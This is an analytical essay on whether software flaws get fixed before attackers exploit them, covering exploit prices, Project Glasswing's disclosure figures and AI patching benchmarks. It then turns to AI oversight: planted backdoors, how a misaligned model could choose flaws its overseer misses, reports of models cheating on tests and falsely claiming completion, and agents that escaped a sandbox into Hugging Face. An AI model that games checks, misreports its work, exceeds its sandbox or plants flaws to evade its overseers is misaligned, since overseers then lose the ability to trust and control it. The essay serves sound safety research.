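Exploit brokers publish the maximum prices they will pay for attacks on given products. They offer the most for taking over a phone remotely. Zerodium, an American broker, began publishing its price lists in 2015. Later competitors include Crowdfense and Advanced Security Solutions, both in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero in Russia.

| Date | Broker | Target | Highest advertised price |
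|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, with no click by the victim | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android phone, with no click | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android phone | $20 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone, with no click | $7 million |
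| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone, by text message | $20 million |

A common and plausible explanation for the rise in exploit prices is that phones have become harder to attack. Better defences make an exploit take longer to build, so the few people who can still build one charge more. Other causes could also raise prices.

Exploit prices depend on demand as well as difficulty. Operation Zero raised its top price for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million in a single announcement, citing high demand. The increase did not reflect a hundredfold rise in the difficulty of attacking phones. Advertised prices are also upper limits, and a broker gains publicity from a large one even if it never pays it.

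Exploit prices also depend on supply. In September 2019, Zerodium raised its top Android price and cut its offer for a one-click iPhone attack from $1.5 million to $1 million. In May 2020 it stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because researchers were offering too many. Prices can therefore fall simply because more people are searching, since iPhones had not lost their defences.

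The price of an attack also depends on how many flaws it uses. If each exploit costs $500,000 and an attack needs two, the attack costs $1 million. If a new layer of defence raises that to four, the price doubles to $2 million, although no single flaw has become harder to exploit. Rising prices may therefore mean that phone owners are safer, because the attack fails if any one of the four exploits fails. They do not show that the window between detecting and exploiting each flaw has widened.

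AI could raise or lower exploit prices. Prices should fall if AI made exploits cheaper to build, or if other people started finding the same flaws sooner, so that each exploit stayed usable for less time. A buyer who values an exploit at $1 million per year of use might pay $7 million if it is likely to last seven years, but only $1 million if it is likely to last one. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need records of brokers' actual sales, the number of exploits offered to them and how long each one worked, but brokers have little reason to publish any of this.

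The existence of the exploit trade is better evidence than its prices. Like the exploits in BUSBY's stock, each zero-day exploit on sale depends on a flaw that the attackers' side found first. The price lists don't include flaws that makers fixed in time.

### When attackers already know the flaw

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, had found one in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. Google said that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they were about to use it. Its analysts had seen signs of the attackers' preparations but could not identify the flaw. They passed the evidence to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw so that SQLite's developers could fix it.

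Google believed that Big Sleep was the first AI agent to directly stop an attempt to exploit a flaw, but the attackers had found the flaw first. Big Sleep found it in time because people had noticed the attackers' preparations and could narrow the search, so the case is weak evidence about whether it would have found the flaw unprompted.

Attackers apparently knew about the cPanel flaw long before cPanel's maker did, and nobody raised the alarm in time. No known evidence connects that attack with AI, and an AI search might easily have found the flaw. When attackers find a flaw first, an overseer can still recover if it learns of their interest before they strike, but if they hide their preparations, it has to find the flaw without that warning.

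## Whether found flaws are fixed before attackers catch up

A software maker that learns of a flaw still has to fix it and get the fix to users before attackers can exploit the flaw. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. The project comes close to a natural experiment because finding flaws suddenly became much easier, while the number of people available to fix them did not grow.

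The project's partner organisations, about 50 at first, use the model on their own software, while Anthropic uses its models on open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The partners found far more flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, based on a survey of only some partners. That count doesn't include fixes, but Anthropic publishes running totals of both finds and fixes for its open-source search, so the open-source search is the better test of whether found flaws are fixed.

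### From candidate to fix

Six outside security firms review each distinct crash or suspected flaw that Anthropic's models report, starting with the most serious. A firm reproduces the problem, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company normally makes a flaw public 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner.

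Outsiders cannot check most of the findings while the details are secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found something fishy about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. A public ledger partly answers this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding by the day the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real.

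The table shows how the totals have changed. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures for reports and fixes at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 | 5,087 |
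| Known to Anthropic to be fixed | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, up from 6% in May.

### Why so few fixes

A person still has to check many of the findings. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by 2 November, about 17% of the total. They confirmed 6,009 of those as real, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many more, so nobody who could fix those flaws has heard of them.

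Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a way to avoid the queue. Since October, projects that sign up for the service have received the models' reports without human review. This is quicker, but maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to those that are keeping up. Most of the service's reports that curl's maintainers assessed in November did not describe vulnerabilities.

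Some maintainers also received more than one report of the same flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but Anthropic's total for 2 November is 3,225. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

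Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design fixes. By November, maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports.

Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to fix on average. But that average could include only the 75 flaws already fixed, out of the 530 that Anthropic had reported at those levels, so it left out the slower repairs among the other 455.

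The later totals show that some repairs have been slow. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, and 629 fixes were known in November. Even if all those fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the reports, or 61%, still had no known fix more than five months later. The true share could be higher, because many of the fixes were probably for flaws reported later. It could be lower, because some reports were duplicates or mistakes and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic.

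### Reading the public ledger

Outside estimates of the project's success are lower than Anthropic's. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger in September and calculated that less than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported only 15 more fixes but nearly 12,000 more findings.

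Over the same two months, Anthropic's count of fixes rose by 208. Part of the difference is probably due to delayed publication, because Anthropic does not name the affected project until the disclosure period ends. Garrity also suspects careless record-keeping. His search is evidence that the ledger is incomplete, because he traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic's total of 629 is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, but it does not measure how many users have installed the fixes.

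Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a second entry about one of its own findings. VulnCheck took the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them, but the number doesn't measure that. Garrity's September analysis has better evidence of rediscovery. It lists 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else may have found those flaws, or programmers may have removed them by accident. An attacker could also have found them before Anthropic reported them.

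Overrating the severity of flaws makes it harder to decide which to fix first. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

Flaws can be fixed much faster when the people who find them also own the code. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for searching a company's own programs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says open-source fixes are slower because they usually depend on volunteers and a private reporting process. The two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not show how much of the delay is due to ownership. Companies also build their products on open-source software, and they may have to wait for the same volunteers to fix those parts.

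VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only 2 of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic. That is reassuring about the public flaws, but most of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix are still secret. If someone attacked one of those, outsiders would have no public entry to match the attack to.

### Whether AI can write the fixes

If people are the bottleneck, AI models could help by also writing the fixes. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in 32 open-source projects. For each flaw, the agent received the program, an input that crashed it and a crash report, and had to correct the code.

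Earlier tests often accepted a fix if the original input no longer crashed the program. Shen and colleagues added two stricter checks. First, they generated other inputs that triggered the same flaw and tested whether the fix stopped those too. Second, they ran the project's own tests and compared the fixed program's behaviour on harmless inputs with that of a version they had repaired by hand.

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of the tasks but produced a correct fix in only 45.3%. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of the tasks and produced a correct fix in 59.2%. In 15.5% of the tasks, its fix stopped the original crash but not all the related ones, and in another 22.5% it stopped all of them but changed how the program behaved. For 67 of the tasks, no agent produced a correct fix. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per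 task increased its rate of correct fixes only to 61.5%.

The most common failure was adding a check where the program crashed without fixing the original mistake. In one task, an agent prevented the crash by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

These flaws were harder to fix than average. Shen and colleagues chose flaws where the mistake and the crash were in different parts of the program, so an agent could not find the mistake from the crash report alone. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the surrounding code, so that agents could not copy a fix they remembered. On an older test without these precautions, Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks, but 22% of its fixes closely resembled the developers' published fixes. Its success rate on ordinary new flaws is probably between 59% and 97%.

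AI can save much of the work of writing fixes, but a maintainer still has to work out which ones are correct. Shen and colleagues could compare each fix with a version they had already repaired, but a maintainer with a new flaw has no such version. Even with that comparison, when they reviewed the Codex fixes that had passed their checks, they found that 7.1% left part of the underlying mistake in place. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security suggests a fix for each flaw it finds, but a person has to approve it before it is used.

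### How attackers learn from a fix

Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, even when the maker publishes only the finished program and not its source code.

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can exploit a flaw when given the program before and after its repair, without the source code or any description of the flaw. Across 100 old flaws from 53 projects, Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 cases and broke into the test machine in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and broke in 6 times, while Kimi K3, a downloadable model, triggered 64 and never broke in. A Codex attempt took about two hours on average and cost $28.

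Wijayadi and colleagues also ran Codex on 20 of the flaws without the repaired version. Access to the repaired version raised the number of flaws Codex could trigger from 11 to 18, and the number of successful break-ins from 2 to 5. The increase in break-ins is only three cases and could be due to chance. But when the researchers read all 26 successful attempts by Codex and Claude, they found that the agents had drawn directly on the fix in 17.

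The main test left out some common defences, so these results do not mean that an AI agent can break into a fifth of unpatched programs. With those defences switched on, Codex repeated only 2 of its 20 break-ins, though some of the drop may be due to differences between runs. Still, a user who takes a month to install a fix gives attackers far more time than these agents needed.

A fix that stops only the original attack is especially dangerous to publish, because it shows attackers where the flaw is without fully closing it. Maintainers could release many such incomplete fixes if they respond to the backlog by accepting AI-written fixes after checking only that the original attack fails.

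The PHP2Shell flaws show that attackers can catch up before a fix is ready, even when defenders have a head start. Researchers using AI models reported the flaws about 67 days before the first known attempted attack. PHP's maintainers released the fix on 21 October, four days after that attempt.

If the attackers found the flaw themselves, their capability had caught up with the defenders'. If they stole the details, the defenders lost their head start through a leak, which becomes more likely the longer a repair takes and the more people it involves. These cases call for different remedies, but a faster repair would have helped in both.

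Users had little time after the release either. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Anyone who waited a week to install the fix was exposed to attacks already known to work.

### The head start from restricted release

Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview first because it expected attackers to have similar models before long. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of that level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. That would give the first partners a head start of seven and a half to thirteen and a half months from the April launch. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get the model. Their head start would be at least two months shorter.

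A head start makes the overseer's lag negative, so the overseer can succeed even against a flaw with no window if the repair takes less time than the head start. With a head start of 7.5 months, a 5-month repair is in time, but a 9-month repair is too late unless the window is longer than 1.5 months.

The first six months of the forecast had passed by early December 2026. Whether it has already come true depends on what counts as widely available. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have since scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, though without the two-hour limit, so Anthropic is no longer the only company with models this capable. Anthropic has also released newer models to the public, but its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the models' safeguards block most security work.

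The Hacker News describes a test of those safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 security tasks. With no safeguards, the model completed 34. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. Defenders whom Anthropic has vetted can apply for one of three levels of access. At the lowest level, the safeguards still blocked 46 tasks. At the next level, they blocked none, and the model again completed 34. An attacker can therefore buy access to the model but has to defeat its safeguards to use it for such tasks. As long as the safeguards work, vetted defenders keep some of their head start after the model goes on general sale.

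Downloadable models are a greater threat to the head start, because whoever runs one can remove its safeguards. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 triggered 64% of the flaws but exploited none. Given descriptions of 50 of them, it exploited one. GPT-5.6 exploited 20% without descriptions, so Kimi K3 was much further behind at exploiting flaws than at finding them. This is only one model on one test, which did not include Mythos Preview, but it suggests that attackers did not yet have an unrestricted model at Mythos Preview's level. The forecast period does not end for nearly six months.

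Maintainers are unlikely to clear Anthropic's backlog in that time. They fixed about 100 of the reported flaws a month between early September and early November. At that rate, they would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reports that had no known fix in November. Many of those reports will turn out not to need a fix, but even if only a quarter do, the work would take about 11 months, not counting new reports or the time users take to install the fixes.

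The head start also helps some defenders much more than others. A bank with access to the model can search its own programs, while a hospital without access depends on its suppliers to find and fix flaws in the software it runs. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP expect attackers using AI to overwhelm many organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, makes much the same case as Brockman for using the time before such attacks spread. It recommends adding other protections to systems that nobody can patch without disrupting essential services, and checking that those protections work.

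Restricted release protects people by making the overseer temporarily stronger than the attacker. If Glasswing succeeds, that would not be evidence that a weaker overseer could have done the same, because a weaker overseer has no lead to offset the repair time, and its lag adds to it. If an overseer is six months behind the attacker and a repair takes five months, a flaw must become detectable more than 11 months before it becomes exploitable to be fixed in time. For the Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found and Mythos Preview exploited, that gap was roughly two months.

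## Whether the security evidence carries over to overseeing AI systems

Restricted release gives defenders a stronger model than attackers have. Plans for overseeing advanced AI often have to assume the reverse, because the model that needs checking is the newest and most capable one, and the people checking it have only their own judgement and older models to rely on.

### How oversight plans use the assumption

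Shah and colleagues base their approach on what they call approximate continuity. They expect general AI capabilities to grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, with each new model only somewhat better than the last. Developers can then test their safety methods on each new model, find out which of their assumptions no longer hold, and prepare for the dangers they expect from the next few models. They therefore do not need methods that would work on an arbitrarily capable system.

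The approach can tolerate occasional jumps in a narrow skill, as long as a model does not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. Shah and colleagues argue that larger jumps are unlikely because a technology that thousands of people work on progresses through many separate advances, and one breakthrough seldom adds much to the total. Scores on narrow tasks sometimes jump, but they almost never go from chance to above 90% between one model scale and the next. The jump in the spring of 2026 was probably tolerable by this standard, because Mythos Preview, though well ahead of the trend, still failed to exploit most of the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test.

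Developers could use AI to supervise AI. For example, they could reward two copies of a model for showing a human judge flaws in each other's answers that the judge might have missed alone. To monitor a model at work, they could have a cheap model read everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable and expensive one.

Small capability steps between models reduce how far the overseer lags behind the model it checks. If each model checks its successor, and successive models are two months of progress apart, the overseer is two months of progress behind. But small steps do not make a danger detectable before it becomes exploitable. If both happen at the same level of capability, the first model able to exploit the danger is checked by one that cannot yet detect it. Small steps also leave little calendar time for repairs if AI research speeds up.

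AI developers have an advantage over most software makers because they can hold back a new model until they have fixed the flaws they find. A slow repair then delays the release instead of leaving users exposed. The advantage disappears if the model can do harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal security test, as Underhill reports in *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (2026). Hugging Face seems to have noticed the intrusion itself, since it was dealing with an "attacker" that turned out to be OpenAI's agents, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the company investigated with a downloadable model, GLM 5.2. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous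 agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reports that the agents had been probing its systems for weeks, so there were signs to detect before the break-in.

The security evidence applies most directly when an AI system attacks ordinary software. The sandbox that contains a model and the tools that monitor it have the same kinds of flaws as browsers and kernels. The evidence applies less directly when the overseer has to judge the model's work, such as the code or research it produces.

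### Flaws chosen to escape the overseer

Most software flaws are accidents, but a misaligned model, meaning one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, could deliberately introduce flaws that the reviewer will overlook.

Suppose a model could plant any of 100 flaws in a program, and the overseer would catch 90 of them. A flaw chosen at random would escape detection 10% of the time, but a model that knew which 10 the overseer misses could succeed every time. Even rough knowledge would help. If the model picked out 17 flaws it expected the overseer to miss and was right about 8 of them, a random choice from those 17 would escape 47% of the time. A detection rate measured on accidental flaws can therefore greatly overstate the share of deliberate flaws an overseer would catch.

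Attackers on the internet also choose which flaws to use, and they can run the overseer's model to learn what it misses. But they usually have to use flaws that already exist, while a model that writes the code can add one that suits its purpose.

On the other hand, an outside attacker usually loses little by failing, while a model that its developer catches may lose its access or be retrained. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of escaping notice, a model that needed three attempts to succeed would get through all three only once in a thousand times. This protects the developer only if someone acts on the first alarm and a single undetected attempt cannot do serious harm.

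### How oversight fares as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had 14 models compete in four games, each with an attacker trying to defeat oversight and an overseer trying to stop it. They scored each model separately as attacker and overseer in each game, using the Elo system from chess. They compared these scores with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers.

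The table shows their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the attacker is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret culprit among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

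The result for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. All four figures extrapolate beyond the data, because the strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to software security. The attacker altered a program from a set of 225 competition-level problems. The attacker won if the altered program passed its original tests, gave a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose, and did not raise suspicion when the overseer read the code. General ability improved attackers' scores much more than overseers'. Still, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded 50% success against the weakest overseers.

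Stronger attackers won more often because more of their planted flaws worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no more likely to escape the overseer than those from weaker models. If attackers kept getting better at building flaws but not at hiding them, their gains would level off once nearly all their flaws worked.

That is encouraging for overseers, but the test was easy in some ways. The planted flaws were simpler than real attacks, and people could often spot them. The attackers were also instructed to deceive, and a model that training had made misaligned may behave differently. An overseer that called every program suspicious would never lose under the game's rules, so the scores give little information about false positives.

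Engels and colleagues also worked out when a chain of small steps is safer than one large one. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. If the attacker's score in a game is *d* points above the overseer's, then

**chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))**

Suppose an attacker and an overseer of equal general ability are evenly matched, and every point of general ability adds one point to either score. An overseer facing an attacker 400 points ahead wins about 9% of the time. Splitting that gap into a chain of four 100-point steps lowers the chance of success to less than 2%, because each step succeeds 36% of the time and all four have to succeed.

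Now suppose that overseeing is the easier job, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability. It then wins 50% of the time in a single 400-point step. With two 200-point steps, it wins each one 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. Small steps therefore help only if the task already favours the overseer. This advantage plays the same role as the window does for software flaws.

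### Backdoors that no efficient observer can detect

In the extreme case, an overseer cannot find a flaw however capable it becomes. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. The model works as well on ordinary applications as one without a backdoor.

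They prove two main results about such backdoors. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. An observer who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures of the kind that secure internet traffic.

In the second result, the observer can inspect everything, including the model's internal numbers and its training data, and still cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, which process their inputs through randomly chosen features. The maker follows the normal training procedure but secretly controls the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that no algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's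 size. These problems concern lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for one kind of model, and finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network for the other.

Where these assumptions hold, no efficient overseer can detect the flaw at any level of capability, while its maker can exploit it from the first day, so reducing the overseer's lag would not help. The results would no longer apply if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. They also show only that a maker can plant such a backdoor deliberately, not that ordinary training would produce one, and the second result does not cover today's large language models.

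Later work has narrowed the threat without removing it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives, instead of finding the backdoor in advance. The attacker changes a model's answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on few others. The defender sees the whole model and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

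They prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Again under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that a defender learns nothing from its workings. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a fast defence works when all inputs are equally likely. It checks whether the input has taken a much longer path through the tree than ordinary inputs usually do.

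Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly later. They note that the analogy is imperfect because nothing makes such a model's bad behaviour depend on a randomly chosen trigger. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuit, although a trained model might be hard to read in a looser sense. The overseer of an AI system may also have a record of the entire training process, which could make detection possible even when examining the finished model alone would not.

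Another approach is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then have it add the results. All three calculations are right in about 61% of attempts, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, without the user learning which inputs were bad.

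This works because addition has a known structure that relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. The paper's methods need the true answers to follow such a structure at least approximately, for example by being close to a linear function. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for questions such as whether a research plan is safe.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot install a backdoor whose hidden rule is easy for the attacker to use but infeasible for a defender to work out. Installing the rule means training a model to learn it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked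 for the attacker. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an attacker can make those hard to obtain.

Kaneko's result does not cover an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or sets the model's weights directly. The danger is therefore greatest when an untrusted party runs the training. An AI agent that trained its own successor would be in that position unless someone else supplied the random numbers and checked that the agent had followed the procedure.

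### Errors that no crash reveals

An overseer can often confirm a software flaw by triggering it, but not when someone must first decide what the program should do. Flaws in reasoning are even harder to confirm. If a model argues that its successor is safe, an overseer can't expose a mistake in the argument by running it on a test input, as they could with a program.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines the plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next agents safe. It argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Some of the necessary judgements have no clear standard of success, and people make them badly. For example, somebody has to decide how much a test of honesty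 reveals about a model's behaviour in real use, and developers cannot safely find out by releasing the model.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain after training to be harder to notice. Developers reward agents for work that reviewers approve, so agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. For example, an untrained agent might make 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training eliminates 76 of those 80 and none of the others, 24 errors remain and reviewers miss 20 of them. The share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 83%.

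Similarly, when AI agents repaired software in a test by Shen and colleagues, a reviewer who checked only for the original crash would have approved most of the best agent's bad fixes.

The errors may also be ones that human reviewers do not look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and puts the test's purpose in the file name, where the model being tested can read it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it.

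Combining many results is also difficult because their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share such assumptions, possibly without anyone knowing which ones.

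Training did improve the work in the example, because the total number of errors fell from 100 to 24. The danger is that people will read too much into a clean review, since the number of errors that reviewers notice fell from 80 to 4 while the number they miss stayed at 20.

The method of Shah and colleagues, in which models expose each other's flaws, is a stronger reply. If a second model pointed out 15 of the 20 hidden errors and the judge could then recognise them, only 5 would remain hidden, and training would start to discourage errors of that kind too. Evidence from software partly supports this, since small models recognised the FreeBSD flaw far more reliably in an isolated function than in a whole file. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the method is enough, because some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgements and existing methods for combining the answers handle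 shared assumptions poorly.

They also concede that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Developers can therefore test their methods on today's models at fairly low risk, as Shah and colleagues propose. Those tests are weaker evidence of how well the methods would perform on models whose work people can no longer judge.

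### Blind spots that models share

A second model is most useful as an overseer if it notices what the first one misses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. After allowing for chance, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

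Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

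*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If a model and its judge are both wrong on the same 20% of questions, the judge will approve a wrong answer on 12% of all questions, compared with about 7% if the two chose their wrong answers at random.

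Asking more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

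These results seem to conflict with Echo's test, in which three models found mostly different flaws in the same software, but the tasks differed. Echo's models searched whole programs, where chance may decide much of what each one finds. Models that all consider the same short question may misjudge it in the same way. With software, an overseer can also investigate a flaw that only one model reports, and a crash may confirm it. There is no such test for a disputed judgement, so the overseer may end up accepting the majority's answer.

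Shared blind spots matter most for honest mistakes, because a similar overseer is likely to make the same ones. A model that plants a flaw on purpose understands the flaw, so an overseer with the same knowledge has a better chance of understanding it too. But a model that resembles its overseer may also be better at predicting what the overseer will miss.

Some errors remain in a model's output even though the model has the knowledge to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in text from someone else. A separate copy of the same model may therefore catch some of the original's mistakes, though not those that occur because both copies lack the relevant knowledge.

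### Attacks on the overseer

AI overseers, like security scanners, have flaws of their own. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI warned that most plans for safe AI use "helper" models to train or check the main model, which might learn to exploit them. The essay rated this risk high when the helper's verdict is the training reward, because fooling the helper then earns the same reward as doing the task well. It rated the risk low to medium for tools that only audit a model.

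The essay's main example was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Another program, trained specifically to beat KataGo, won 97% of their games, though its training used less than 14% of the computing power that KataGo's did. An overseer can therefore lose to a system that is less capable overall but has learned its particular weaknesses, and its lead in general capability is then little evidence that it is safe.

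Models have since become far more capable, and they still exploit the checks on their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of similar tasks. The tests were designed to reveal this behaviour, so the figures do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use or how often they fool an overseer that is looking for cheating.

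Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of training. Shah and colleagues suggest this for monitors, since a model penalised whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. But even if developers use a check only to choose between finished models, they select to some extent for misaligned models that it misses. Suppose a check catches 90% of misaligned models, and a developer discards each model that fails and trains another. If the training method always produces misaligned models, one will pass after about ten attempts on average.
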